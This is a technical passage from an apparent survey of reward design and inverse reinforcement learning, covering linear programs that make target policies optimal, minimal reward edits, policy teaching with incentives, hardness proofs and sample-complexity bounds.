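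Lazzati and Metelli describe planning with an arbitrary feasible reward as a best-case method, since it is sure to succeed only if the chosen reward happens to be the expert's. Averaging over the feasible set makes the choice less arbitrary but still requires a convention about which rewards to average. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a more modest goal, guaranteeing that the resulting policy performs as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, but not that their algorithms recover that reward.

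Some margins provide evidence about the true reward. If we know that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least 0.2 under that reward, we can add this as a constraint, which may exclude rewards that the demonstrations alone allow. Kim and colleagues show that such gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. If the second demonstrator also outperforms a third by at least 0.3, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.5, which rules out every degenerate reward.

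A designer can reply that there is no true reward to recover. For Alice, the designer in Abel and colleagues' paper, any reward that realizes her acceptable policies in the given environment solves the problem, so she can choose among these rewards for practical reasons, such as numerical safety or faster learning. But if she expects the actions' effects to change, the two rewards for π21 are no longer interchangeable, and she has to include the possible environments in the program.

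## Analysis of reward changes: the smallest edit that makes a policy optimal

Designers often start with a reward that already expresses something they want, such as a working score or the preferences of the agent they hope to influence. The task is then to change that reward as little as possible while making a target policy optimal by a margin. In the notation used so far, the program for a target policy π and an old reward R_old is

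minimize the distance between R and R_old, subject to

v(s) = R(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s'|s,π(s)) v(s') for every state s, and

v(s) ≥ R(s,a) + δ + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') for every action a other than π(s).

The constraints are linear in R and v, and lowering the reward of every non-target action far enough always satisfies them. *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (2025) places such problems in inverse linear optimization, which usually aims to change a linear program's objective as little as possible so that a given solution becomes optimal. Here the linear program is the planning problem, which maximizes ρ · R, and the given solution is the target's visits.

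The choice of distance determines the type of program. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and as with the L1 penalty, one extra variable for each reward makes the program linear. The L∞ distance is the largest absolute change, so it needs only one extra variable. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Minimizing the sum of squares gives the same reward and makes the problem a convex quadratic program. Its best reward is always unique, which the other two distances do not guarantee.

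### The three distances in the alternating environment

Suppose the old reward in the alternating environment is 0 for a1 and 1 for a2, and the target is π11. Both actions lead to the same next state, so a1's action value exceeds a2's by δ exactly when a1's reward exceeds a2's by δ. The old reward for a1 is 1 lower than for a2, so in each state the increase for a1 and the cut for a2 must add up to 1 + δ.

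The L1 distance is the same for every split, so the solver may raise a1 by the whole amount, cut a2 by the whole amount, or do some of each. The L∞ distance is smallest when both rewards change by (1 + δ)/2. With only two actions, the L2 distance gives the same split. A third action that also leads to the other state and pays 1 separates all three distances. For δ = 0.2, the rewards in each state become:

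| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest L1 change | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest L2 change | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Smallest L∞ change | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under L1, the smallest edit raises a1, because one increase widens two gaps. Under L2, the smallest edit also relies mainly on raising a1 but keeps individual changes from becoming large. Under L∞, all three changes are equal in size. If one state requires a change of 0.6 and others need less, a solver minimizing L∞ can unnecessarily change the other rewards by up to 0.6, provided that the constraints still hold.

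### How far the old reward prevents ties

Staying close to an informative reward usually keeps the program from returning the zero reward. Suppose the old reward already favors the target in s1, with 1 for a1 and 0 for a2, and only s0 needs correcting. Even with δ = 0, the smallest L2 change sets both rewards in s0 to 0.5 and leaves those in s1 unchanged. This change has size 0.71, compared with 1.41 for setting all the rewards to zero. Under the new reward, π11 still beats every policy that takes a2 in s1.

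But π11 now ties with π21. If the target was not optimal before, the nearest reward that makes it optimal always lies on the boundary of the feasible set, where some other action is equally good. When the old reward favors a2 in both states and δ = 0, every smallest edit gives the two actions the same reward in each state, so all four policies tie. A positive margin is still necessary, and it has to be large enough to matter to the agent. If the old reward is zero, the L∞ program becomes the earlier one that fixes the margin and minimizes the largest reward.

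In inverse reinforcement learning, a prior guess about the expert's reward can replace the old reward. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) selects a reward from the feasible set by minimizing a function that measures its mismatch with prior knowledge, such as its distance from a guess. Unlike a margin, a well-founded guess is evidence about which feasible reward is the true one. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) formulates inverse reinforcement learning as a convex quadratic program whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. Such a reward might not meet every margin, so the program includes a slack variable for each state and action.

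### Policy teaching with limited incentives

*Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) studies a designer who can add to an agent's reward but cannot replace it, like a teacher who offers prizes for good study habits. The designer adds a nonnegative incentive Δ(s) to the agent's state-only reward R(s). The expected discounted total of these incentives under the target policy cannot exceed a budget. The linear program minimizes this total, subject to Ng and Russell's inequalities for R + Δ with a small ε in place of zero on the right.

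In the stay-or-switch environment, suppose the agent values s0 at 1 and s1 at 0, and the designer wants the agent to follow π21, which goes to s1 and stays. The inequalities require s1 to be worth at least ε more than s0 after the incentives, so the cheapest choice is Δ(s1) = 1 + ε and Δ(s0) = 0. Since π21 makes 9 discounted visits to s1, the expected spending is 9(1 + ε), so the program has no solution with a budget of 5.

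This objective weights each incentive by how often the agent collects it, whereas the distances above count a change equally wherever it occurs. Without the ban on negative incentives, the program would have no minimum, because subtracting any c > 0 from the reward in both states would reduce spending by 10c and leave every policy comparison unchanged.

An incentive also has to be large enough relative to the agent's existing reward. Zhang and Parkes illustrate this with a five-dollar discount on a car. They also note that incentives for state-action pairs can support any policy. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for several agents in a game. The planner can always achieve the desired outcome because incentives in its model can reshape each agent's costs as needed.

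A designer who doesn't know the agent's reward can learn about it from the agent's responses to incentives. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the agent initially follows π12, which implies that R(s0) is at least R(s1). The designer offers an extra reward of 1 in s1. If the agent moves there and stays, the designer has succeeded. If it keeps to π12, R(s0) must exceed R(s1) by at least 1, and the next offer must be larger. Each failed offer adds linear inequalities on R. Zhang and Parkes prove that the process ends after finitely many offers, either with a suitable incentive or with a proof that none exists within the limits. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, give conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically, and extend the method to targets that specify only part of a policy.

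*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also adapts rewards to the learner, but to make progress fast rather than to keep the change small. In one proof, the learner starts by choosing actions at random and, after each update, chooses with equal probability among the actions with the highest immediate reward. The designer repeatedly gives the lowest allowed reward to the worst action still in use, so the learner drops one action each time until only the target action remains.

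The problem becomes much harder when the designer wants the best policy achievable within the budget instead of a fixed target policy. Zhang and Parkes prove in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008) that this problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items under a weight limit. The agent decides one by one whether to take each item and dislikes its weight, so the designer must add enough reward to offset the weight of every item the agent takes. The added rewards are easy to compute for a fixed set of items, but n items have 2ⁿ possible sets.

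### Checking only neighbouring policies

A margin on start-state value requires comparing the target policy only with the policies that differ from it in one state. If the target beats each of these neighbours by ε, it beats every other policy by ε. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues prove this for average reward per step in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) and extend it to discounted reward in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020). The same mathematics describes tampering with a learner's rewards.

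When there is only one acceptable policy, its neighbours are the fringe. The earlier fringe argument then gives the same result, because every other policy has a start-state value no higher than some neighbour's. Abel and colleagues' version also covers sets of several policies.

Rakhsha and colleagues assume that every policy visits every state, and the result can fail without this assumption. In the stay-or-switch environment, suppose staying gives a reward of 1 in s0 and 2 in s1, and switching gives 0. The policy π12 stays in s0 and earns 10. Its neighbour π22 earns 0, and its other neighbour, π11, also earns 10 because it behaves identically from s0. But π21, which differs from π12 in both states, earns 18.

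Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, drop this assumption and require the target to beat only those policies that differ from it in a state it reaches. Their convex program sets a margin on action values in each such state by dividing ε by the fewest visits a deviating policy can make to that state. This margin can be larger than necessary. If the target stays in s0, a deviating policy may visit s0 only once, as π21 does, so the program requires a margin of ε there. The policy π22, which visits s0 5.263 times, then loses to the target by at least 5.263ε. Banihashem and colleagues bound how much this can add to the reward change.

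An exact program is also possible, although it is not in their paper. For each state s that the target reaches and each other action a there, we add a separate set of values w. These satisfy the Bellman inequalities of an environment in which a is the only action available in s, and we require

w(s0) ≤ ρ^π · R − ε.

By the duality argument used earlier, w(s0) is at least the value of every policy that takes a in s, and some w attains the highest of these values. The constraint therefore holds for some w exactly when the target beats all of those policies by at least ε. With 10 states and 4 actions, the program for a single target needs at most 30 vectors w of 10 values each, so it remains small.

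### When any admissible policy will do

Banihashem and colleagues consider a designer who only wants to keep the agent away from certain actions. Each state has a list of admissible actions, and a policy is admissible if it takes only listed actions in the states it reaches. Under the new reward, every deterministic policy within ε of the optimum must be admissible. The designer minimizes the L2 distance between the new and old rewards, minus λ times the agent's return under the old reward, where λ sets the importance of performance.

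This condition is weaker than equal or range realization because an admissible policy may have a low value. It can be applied to any set of policies, including the XOR set {π12, π21}, which has neither kind of realization. Starting from the old reward of 0 for a1 and 1 for a2, the designer can make π12 the only optimal policy by changing rewards in s0, or π21 by changing them in s1. For a start-state margin of 1, the required reward gap between the two actions is 1/5.263 = 0.19 in s0 and 1/4.737 = 0.211 in s1. The L2 changes are 0.841 and 0.856, so π12 needs the smaller change.

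When actions do not affect transitions, the states separate in this way and the problem is easy. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, in each state, a best target takes the admissible action with the highest old reward. The smallest L2 edit raises that action's reward and lowers any competing rewards above a threshold to that threshold. The L2 row of the earlier table shows an example with a threshold of 0.6.

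In general environments, the size of the required edit depends on how much return the designer has to give up. Let D be the gap in value, scaled by 1−γ, between the best policy under the old reward and the best admissible one. Each scaled value is a weighted average of rewards, so an edit that changes no reward by more than c changes the gap between two policies by at most 2c. Making an admissible policy optimal therefore requires changing at least one reward by D/2 or more. For λ = 0, Banihashem and colleagues state the weaker bound (1−γ)D/2, which is ten times smaller at γ = 0.9.

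### Why the cheapest admissible edit is hard to find

Finding some reward that keeps the agent to admissible actions is easy, since a large enough penalty on every inadmissible action always works. The difficulty is in finding the cheapest change. For λ = 0, Banihashem and colleagues prove that, for any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems whose smallest edit has size at most ξ from problems whose smallest edit is larger than

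ξ × √((|S||A|)^(1−p)),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The result holds for any fixed ε > 0 and any fixed γ between 0 and 1. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee an edit within this factor of the smallest one. For p = 0.1, the factor is about 63 when |S||A| is 10,000.

The proof encodes a covering problem. Given 3k elements and a list of three-element sets, the question is whether k of the sets cover every element exactly once. The environment has a state for each element and a state for each set. In an element's state, the agent can take an inadmissible action or go to any set that contains the element. The admissible actions initially fall short of the required margin, but adding 1 to a set's reward lets them reach it for all three of the set's elements.

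Another state prevents the designer from raising the reward of every set. Its inadmissible action leads to a randomly chosen set, so the action's value becomes too high if the sets' rewards add up to much more than k. If k sets cover all the elements, raising their rewards by 1 each solves the problem with an edit of L2 norm √k. Otherwise, the designer also has to change rewards in the element states or the additional state. The construction includes many copies of these states, so every such edit has a large L2 norm.

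A target policy specifies which set each element's state leads to. A convex program can find the smallest edit for any one target, but 30 elements that each belong to two sets give more than a billion (2³⁰) targets. The covering problem is hard because one reward change can serve several states, so the choice that needs the smallest edit in one state depends on the choices in the others. The number of targets alone does not make it hard, since there can be just as many when actions do not affect transitions, and the designer can then choose for each state separately.

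Banihashem and colleagues therefore use a local search. It starts from the admissible policy with the highest return under the old reward, forbids that policy's action in one state at a time, and keeps the new best policy if forcing it gives a better balance between the size of the reward edit and the return. The search always stops, and its result is at least as good as its starting point by that measure. However, it may miss a target that needs a smaller edit but requires changes in several states at once.

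## Complexity results: what the programs cost to solve

The computation needed to construct a reward depends mainly on the size of the linear program, and the same problem can be written as programs of very different sizes. Comparing a target policy with every other deterministic policy requires exponentially many constraints. Comparing it only with its neighbours, or adding one auxiliary value per state, requires a few hundred constraints even for 100 states.

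### Program sizes

The table gives the size of each formulation for one target policy, n states and k actions. The counts exclude the bounds on the rewards, and those in the first two rows include the margin ε as an unknown.

| Formulation | Unknowns | Constraints | 4 states, 3 actions | 100 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deterministic policies | nk + 1 | kⁿ − 1 | 13 and 80 | 401 and 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
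| Fringe | nk + 1 | n(k−1) | 13 and 8 | 401 and 300 |
| Bellman inequalities | nk + n | nk + 1 | 16 and 13 | 500 and 401 |
| Allowed actions | none | none | 12 yes/no entries | 400 yes/no entries |

The fringe program has the fewest constraints but needs the most preparation. With 100 states and 4 actions, we first have to solve 301 systems of 100 linear equations, one for the visits of the target and one for those of each of its 300 neighbours. The Bellman form, which Kim and colleagues use, needs only the target's visits. Each of its inequalities contains one reward, the value of the current state and the values of the possible next states, so the inequalities are short when each action has few possible next states. However, the Bellman form only requires the target to be optimal, so we have to add a margin on the slack to exclude ties.

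A table of allowed actions can describe a huge set of policies. If a designer allows two of the four actions in each of 100 states, the set contains 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, policies. The table has only 400 entries, and the designer can assign a reward of 0 to allowed actions and −1 to all others without solving a linear program.

If range realization compares each acceptable policy with each fringe policy, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues count the constraints for this version in their appendix, but a mistake about the size of the fringe makes their count too low. In the larger environment, ten acceptable policies can have a fringe of 3,000 policies, which gives 30,000 comparisons.

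The threshold c from the earlier range program reduces this to 3,010 constraints, one for each acceptable or fringe policy, without changing the largest possible margin. If a reward satisfies the direct comparisons, we can set c to the highest value of any fringe policy, and every acceptable policy then has a value of at least c + ε. Conversely, subtracting a fringe policy's constraint from an acceptable policy's constraint gives their direct comparison.

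### What "polynomial time" means here

Abel and colleagues prove that an algorithm can construct a suitable reward, or determine that none exists, in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The input consists of the environment and the designer's list of policies or comparisons. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has at most 40,000 transition probabilities, but the list can be far longer.

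Abel and colleagues estimate that solving the program for an ordering with N constraints takes on the order of N³ steps. With 4 states and 3 actions, a complete ranking contains 81 policies and N³ is about half a million. With 10 states and 4 actions, it contains more than a million policies and N³ is about 10¹⁸. With 100 states, the ranking is too long to write down. Although the running time is polynomial in the length of the ranking, for a complete ranking it grows exponentially with the number of states.

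Abel and colleagues also state that N is at most the number of policies. This holds for a complete ranking, where comparing each policy with the next one is enough, but a partial ordering can need more comparisons. If a designer places 40 of the 81 policies above the other 41 without ordering the policies within each group, there are 40 × 41 = 1,640 comparisons. The program is still polynomial in the length of the input if the input lists every comparison. A threshold variable would again reduce the number of comparisons, here to 81.

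Sets of acceptable policies can also be long because they have to include every variant of a policy in the states it never reaches. With four actions per state, a policy that reaches 90 of the 100 states has 4¹⁰, or about a million, such variants. Keeping only one of them is unsafe for the fringe program, because a neighbour that changes an action in a reached state may enter the other 10 states, so its value can depend on the actions there. The table of allowed actions avoids the problem by allowing one action in each of the 90 reached states and all four actions elsewhere.

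The polynomial-time result does not cover tasks that the designer describes by a short rule instead of a list. For example, exponentially many policies satisfy the rule "take a1 in at least half of the states", so an algorithm that starts by listing them takes exponential time in the length of the rule.

### Why rewards of 0 and 1 make the problem hard

Abel and colleagues allow rewards to take any real value in their algorithms. They prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if every reward must be 0 or 1, the reward depends only on the next state, and the designer specifies a list of comparisons between policies.

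The proof turns any instance of monotone 3-SAT, a known NP-hard problem, into a reward-design problem. An instance consists of true-or-false variables and clauses that each combine three of them. Each clause is either positive, such as "x or y or z", which requires at least one of its variables to be true, or negative, such as "not-x or not-y or not-z", which requires at least one to be false. Solving the instance means deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause.

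The agent makes a single choice in the start state. Each action leads at random to one of several final states, which pay their reward once, on arrival. A policy therefore amounts to one action, and its value is the average reward of the final states that the action can lead to. The final states are F, T and, for each variable x, a pair of states called x and not-x. With a correction to the last row, the construction is as follows:

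| Action | Leads with equal probability to | Required comparison | Effect when rewards are 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False" | F | worse than "true" | F pays 0 |
| "True" | T | better than "false" | T pays 1 |
| One for each variable x | x, not-x | better than "false", worse than "true" | exactly one of the two states pays 1 |
| One for each positive clause | x, y, z | better than "false" | at least one of x, y, z pays 1 |
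| One for each negative clause | not-x, not-y, not-z | better than "false" | at least one of not-x, not-y, not-z pays 1 |

The rewards of x and not-x now represent whether the variable is true or false. If an assignment satisfies the formula, assigning reward 1 to the states that match it satisfies every comparison. Conversely, any 0/1 reward that satisfies the comparisons gives a satisfying assignment. For v variables and c clauses, the conversion produces 2v + 2 final states, v + c + 2 actions and 2v + c + 1 comparisons, so it is fast. A polynomial-time algorithm for 0/1 rewards would therefore solve monotone 3-SAT in polynomial time.

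As printed, the proof requires the action for a negative clause to be worse than "true", when it should be better than "false". The printed comparison only ensures that at least one of not-x, not-y and not-z yields 0. At least one variable must then be true, whereas the clause requires at least one to be false. Making every variable true would therefore satisfy all the comparisons for any formula, even an unsatisfiable one. Correcting the comparison repairs the proof, and the theorem still holds.

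Real-valued rewards avoid the difficulty because they can take values between 0 and 1. For example, a formula could have five variables, with a positive and a negative clause for each of the ten possible triples. Any assignment gives at least three variables the same value, so it violates one of the 20 clauses, and no 0/1 reward satisfies all 31 comparisons. But if the reward is 0 at F, 1 at T and 1/2 at every other final state, every variable action and clause action has value 1/2 and all 31 comparisons hold. The same reward works for every formula, so its existence doesn't show whether the formula has a solution.

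Although this compromise needs only three reward values, restricting rewards to 0, 1/2 and 1 would not make the general problem easy. We can adapt the proof because Abel and colleagues' orderings allow ties. First, we add a final state H and require F to be worse than H and H to be worse than T, which sets their rewards to 0, 1/2 and 1. For each variable state x, we then add a final state x' and require that going to x' tie with an equal chance of going to x or F. Since F has a reward of 0, the reward of x' must be half that of x. If x had a reward of 1/2, x' would need 1/4, which is not allowed, so x must have a reward of 0 or 1. Once we do the same for every not-x, the original proof works again.

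The hardness does not extend to equal realization with state-action rewards. The reward with values 0 and −1 realizes every set of policies that has an equal realization, and adding 1 to all rewards changes the values to 1 and 0 without changing how any policies compare.

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from NP, a question that Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, lists among those AI has not solved. NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case, so a designer can still try a practical solver for logical formulas on a particular 0/1 problem. A recent algorithm refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP about how hard these formulas are to solve. Fortnow expects no practical improvement from that algorithm and predicts that it will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established method for solving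 the formulas.

### A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming

Without the restriction to a few values, reward construction remains a linear program. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Khachiyan had already proved that the ellipsoid method runs in polynomial time, but that this time depends on the number of bits in the input. Longer numbers slow each arithmetic operation and increase the number of operations the method may need. Abel and colleagues' estimate of N³ steps leaves out this dependence.

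On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations it uses is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints. Kalai (2026) describes it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* as one of several major advances in the field.

For reward design, this removes the last dependence of the operation count on the number of digits. Listing the fringe involves no arithmetic on probabilities. Computing a policy's visits means solving n linear equations, which takes on the order of n³ operations by ordinary elimination, however long the numbers are. The linear program is the only other step, so the number of operations needed to decide whether a reward can express a task now has a bound that depends only on the numbers of states, actions and listed policies or comparisons.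 Changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.999999 does not raise this bound. Writing the transition probabilities with 60 digits instead of 6 does not raise it either, though it makes each multiplication slower.

The improvement applies to range realization, policy orderings, state-only rewards and rewards that must work in several environments. It does not change the number of constraints, so a complete ranking of the policies for 100 states is still impractical. It also leaves the 0/1 problem hard, because that problem is not a linear program. It makes little difference to equal realization with state-action rewards, since the allowed-actions test depends only on which transitions have positive probability.

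OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, so no simplex method that moves only along the edges of the feasible region can run in polynomial time in every case. Huiberts sees little practical relevance here because the smallest counterexample has a dimension of about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ and practical simplex solvers do not follow the idealized method.

### When the largest margin is exactly zero

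Algorithm 1's answer depends on whether the largest margin is positive. Ordinary solvers use floating-point numbers, which round after about 16 digits, so they cannot reliably distinguish a margin of zero from a tiny positive one.

The set {π11} in the stay-or-switch environment shows how the test can fail. The neighbouring policy π12 has the same visits as π11, so the largest margin is exactly zero. If rounding errors change the computed visits of π12 from 10 to 9.999999999999998, the program with rewards between −1 and 1 finds a margin of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the test incorrectly accepts the set. Without bounds on the rewards, larger rewards could magnify this error until the margin looked large.

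Requiring the margin to exceed a tolerance such as 10⁻⁶ prevents this mistake but can reject sets that are realizable. Suppose an agent reaches some state with probability 10⁻⁸ one step after the start and never again, and its action there affects only the immediate reward. At γ = 0.9, a wrong action there lowers the start-state value by at most 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ × 2 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. A reward can still make the target strictly better, but only by a margin far below the tolerance.

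Huiberts mentions that practical solvers use perturbation, slightly changing the bounds or objective coefficients to speed up the search. This hardly affects a margin of 0.1, but it can make a margin of zero positive unless the solver undoes the change before reporting the answer.

Exact fractions resolve such ties. In the alternating environment, the visits are 100/19 and 90/19, and the equation that rules out the XOR set holds without rounding. We can also find a candidate answer with a fast floating-point solver and then verify it exactly. We confirm that a set is realizable by converting the proposed rewards to fractions and checking every inequality, or that it is unrealizable by checking a certificate of infeasibility. For equal realization with state-action rewards, the allowed-actions test avoids the problem because it doesn't compute a margin.

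### When there are too many constraints to list

For environments with very many states, Ng and Russell write a state-only reward as a weighted sum of known features and impose their inequalities only at a sample of states. A weighted sum of a few features may not satisfy every inequality, so they penalize violations instead of forbidding them.

Sampling states shortens the program but weakens its guarantee that the chosen policy is optimal. With 100 states and 4 actions, sampling 20 states reduces the number of inequalities from 300 to 60. If a given reward violates an inequality in only one state, a random sample of 20 misses that state with probability 80%. Solving the program also fits the reward to the sampled states, so satisfying the inequalities there is weak evidence that the reward satisfies them in the other states.

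Features reduce the number of unknown rewards. Abbeel and Ng use a grid of 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. A state-only reward then has 64 unknown weights instead of 16,384 unknown values. But using features can also exclude every useful reward. In the stay-or-switch environment, a single feature that covers both states allows only constant rewards, under which all policies are equally good.

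Features alone do not make the Bellman form small. With four actions, the grid still needs 16,384 auxiliary values and 65,536 inequalities. By contrast, a comparison between two policies involves only the 64 weights, because each policy's value depends only on the discounted total it collects of each feature. Abbeel and Ng therefore add policies to the program one at a time:

- Start with an arbitrary policy.
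- Find the reward weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin t.
- Stop if t is at most a chosen accuracy.
- Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for the new reward, add it to the list and repeat.

The planner finds the policy that most violates the requirement that the expert be optimal, so nobody has to list the policies in advance. A similar procedure constructs a reward for a known target. In the stay-or-switch environment, for example, the target might be π21, with state-action rewards between −1 and 1 and only π11 on the initial list. The largest margin over π11 is 20, which requires rewards of −1 for staying in s0 and 1 for both leaving s0 and staying in s1. The reward for leaving s1 does not affect this margin, so a solver may set it to 1, in which case π22 ties with the target at a value of 10.

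After we add π22 to the list, the program lowers the rewards for leaving s0 and s1 to −1. The target now beats both listed policies by 18. The remaining policy, π12, has the same visits as π11, so the search is complete and 18 is the largest margin over all policies. In larger environments, the procedure may also stop after adding a small fraction of the policies. It always stops because there are finitely many deterministic policies.

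For d features, Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm reaches accuracy ε after a number of rounds on the order of

d / ((1−γ)²ε²) × log(d / ((1−γ)ε)).

The number of states does not appear in this bound, but it does affect how much computation is needed to solve the planning problem in each round. Each round's optimization is quadratic instead of linear because Abbeel and Ng limit the sum of the squared weights. Keeping each weight between −1 and 1 instead would make it a linear program, as in the example.

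Abbeel and Ng's algorithm may stop without finding a reward that makes the expert optimal. It stops when, for each reward of the allowed size, some listed policy is at most ε worse than the expert. A single mixture of the listed policies then performs nearly as well as the expert under all of these rewards, including the expert's unknown one. This is enough for imitation, but a designer who needs a reward has to keep adding policies until none beats the target under the reward found.

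### A linear program that returns a policy

Linear programming can also solve the imitation problem directly. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) assume the true reward is an unknown weighted average of d known basis rewards. Their program finds the visits of a new policy that maximize a number B, subject to flow balance and one constraint for each basis reward. Each of these constraints requires the new policy to outperform the expert by at least B under that basis reward. The new policy's probability of taking an action in a state is that action's share of the visits to the state.

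The result is a single policy, possibly randomized, that does at least as well as the expert under every weighted average of the basis rewards. The visits and B are the only unknowns. Syed and colleagues give a typical solver's running time as on the order of (nk + d)^3.5. They note that it also depends on the number of bits, and that solvers tend to be much faster in practice.

A reward does appear in the dual of this program. The dual variables for the basis rewards are non-negative weights w that sum to 1, and those for the flow balance are auxiliary values v. With R as the weighted average of the basis rewards, the dual is

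minimize v(s0) − ρ^π · R, subject to the Bellman inequalities for R,

where π is the expert's policy. This is the duality gap from the Bellman form, so the dual finds the weighted average under which the expert comes closest to being optimal. If the smallest gap is zero, the expert is optimal under that reward.

Even so, the reward may be degenerate. In the stay-or-switch environment, let one basis reward equal 1 only in s0 and the other equal 1 only in s1, and let the expert follow π22, which always switches. The expert earns 5.263 under the first and 4.737 under the second. Since every policy makes 10 discounted visits in total, none can earn more than the expert under both, so the largest B is zero. The program returns a policy that visits each state as often as the expert does, although it may sometimes stay where the expert switches. The only dual solution weights the two basis rewards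 equally, which gives a constant reward of 1/2, under which all policies earn the same total.

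## Statistical theory: rewards inferred from samples

The linear programs so far treat the transition probabilities and the policy as known. An observer usually has to estimate both by counting where each action leads and noting which actions the expert takes. The coefficients of the inequalities are then noisy, so a reward that satisfies all the estimated inequalities may violate the true ones.

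For example, suppose the expert follows π21 in the stay-or-switch environment with γ = 0.9, but switching in s0 fails 1% of the time and leaves the agent in s0. An observer who tries this action 100 times has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no failure and concluding that it always works. Suppose also that the reward is 0.9 for staying in s0, 1 for staying in s1 and 0 for switching. In the estimated environment, π21 earns 9 from s0, the same as staying there forever, so the reward is feasible. In the true environment, π21 earns 8.991 from s0, so staying there is better.

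Lowering the reward for staying in s0 from 0.9 to 0.899 corrects the mistake by making π21 optimal again, so a nearby reward is feasible in the true environment.

### When a small error has a large effect

With state-only rewards, the estimated feasible set may contain nothing close to some truly feasible rewards. In an example with states s0 and s1, action a1 leads to s1 with probability 0.51 and a2 leads there with probability 0.5, whichever state the agent is in. An expert who always takes a1 is optimal when R(s1) ≥ R(s0). If the observer estimates a1's probability as 0.49, the inequality reverses. The reward R(s0) = −1, R(s1) = 1 is truly feasible, but every reward in the estimated set differs from it by at least 1 in some state. With 100 samples of a1, the standard error is 0.05, so such mistakes are common.

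State-action rewards avoid the jump. In the estimated environment, a2 is better than a1 by only 0.9 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.018. Raising the reward for a1 in s0 by 0.018 and lowering the reward for a2 in s1 by the same amount makes the expert optimal again.

Metelli and colleagues (2023) give examples of this kind for three common restrictions: state-only rewards, rewards that must be the same at every step of a fixed-length task, and rewards with a required margin. A required margin can even leave the estimated set empty. In the two-state example, state-only rewards between −1 and 1 allow an action gap of at most 0.018. If the observer estimates 0.502 instead of 0.51, the largest gap falls to 0.0036, and a program that requires a gap of 0.01 has no solution.

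The required accuracy of the estimates depends on β, the guaranteed gap in Komanduru and Honorio's strict separability assumption. Suppose each estimated coefficient in their constraints F · R ≥ 1 is off by at most e, with e below β. Dividing the best true reward by β − e gives a reward that satisfies the estimated constraints and whose absolute values sum to 1/(β − e). The program minimizes this sum, so the sum for its solution is no larger. The solution's true gaps are therefore at least 1 − e/(β − e), which is positive when e is below β/2. In the two-state example β is 0.01, so the true gaps stay positive if the errors are below 0.005.

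Since sampling errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, halving β quadruples the data needed. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) prove that on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough for n states and k actions. Metelli and colleagues report that in a 2021 paper the same pair proved a lower bound of order n log n trajectories for two actions. These bounds do not match, and both concern finding one suitable reward, which is easier than estimating the whole feasible set.

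### Measuring the error between two sets

Metelli and colleagues compare the true and estimated feasible sets using the Hausdorff distance. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any entry. For each reward in either set, we find the distance to the nearest reward in the other set. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances.

For tasks with H steps and rewards between −1 and 1, they prove that this distance is at most 2D/(1 + D), where D is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps h, of

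(H − h + 1) × (e(s,a) + Σ |P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)|), summed over next states s'.

Here P̂ is the estimate of P, and e(s,a) is 1 if the observer is wrong about whether the expert ever takes a in s and is 0 otherwise. Both may vary with the step. If the task has 10 steps, the observer knows the expert's actions, and the errors in the next-state probabilities add up to at most 0.01 for each action, then D is at most 0.1 and the sets are at most 0.18 apart.

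Because of the term e(s,a), learning about rare actions takes many samples. If an expert takes an action once in 1,000 visits to a state, that action must be optimal there, but an observer needs about 3,000 visits for a 95% chance of seeing it.

### How many samples are enough

In the bounds below, ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it. The easiest setting for the observer is a simulator that returns a random next state and an expert action for any state, action and step. Metelli and colleagues prove that some problems require a number of queries on the order of

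H³nk(n + log(1/δ))/ε²,

and that querying every state, action and step equally often is enough, up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³ in both bounds.

The two bounds grow at the same rate, but their constants differ greatly. For 10 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the lower bound is about 25,000 queries and the upper bound is about 7 billion.

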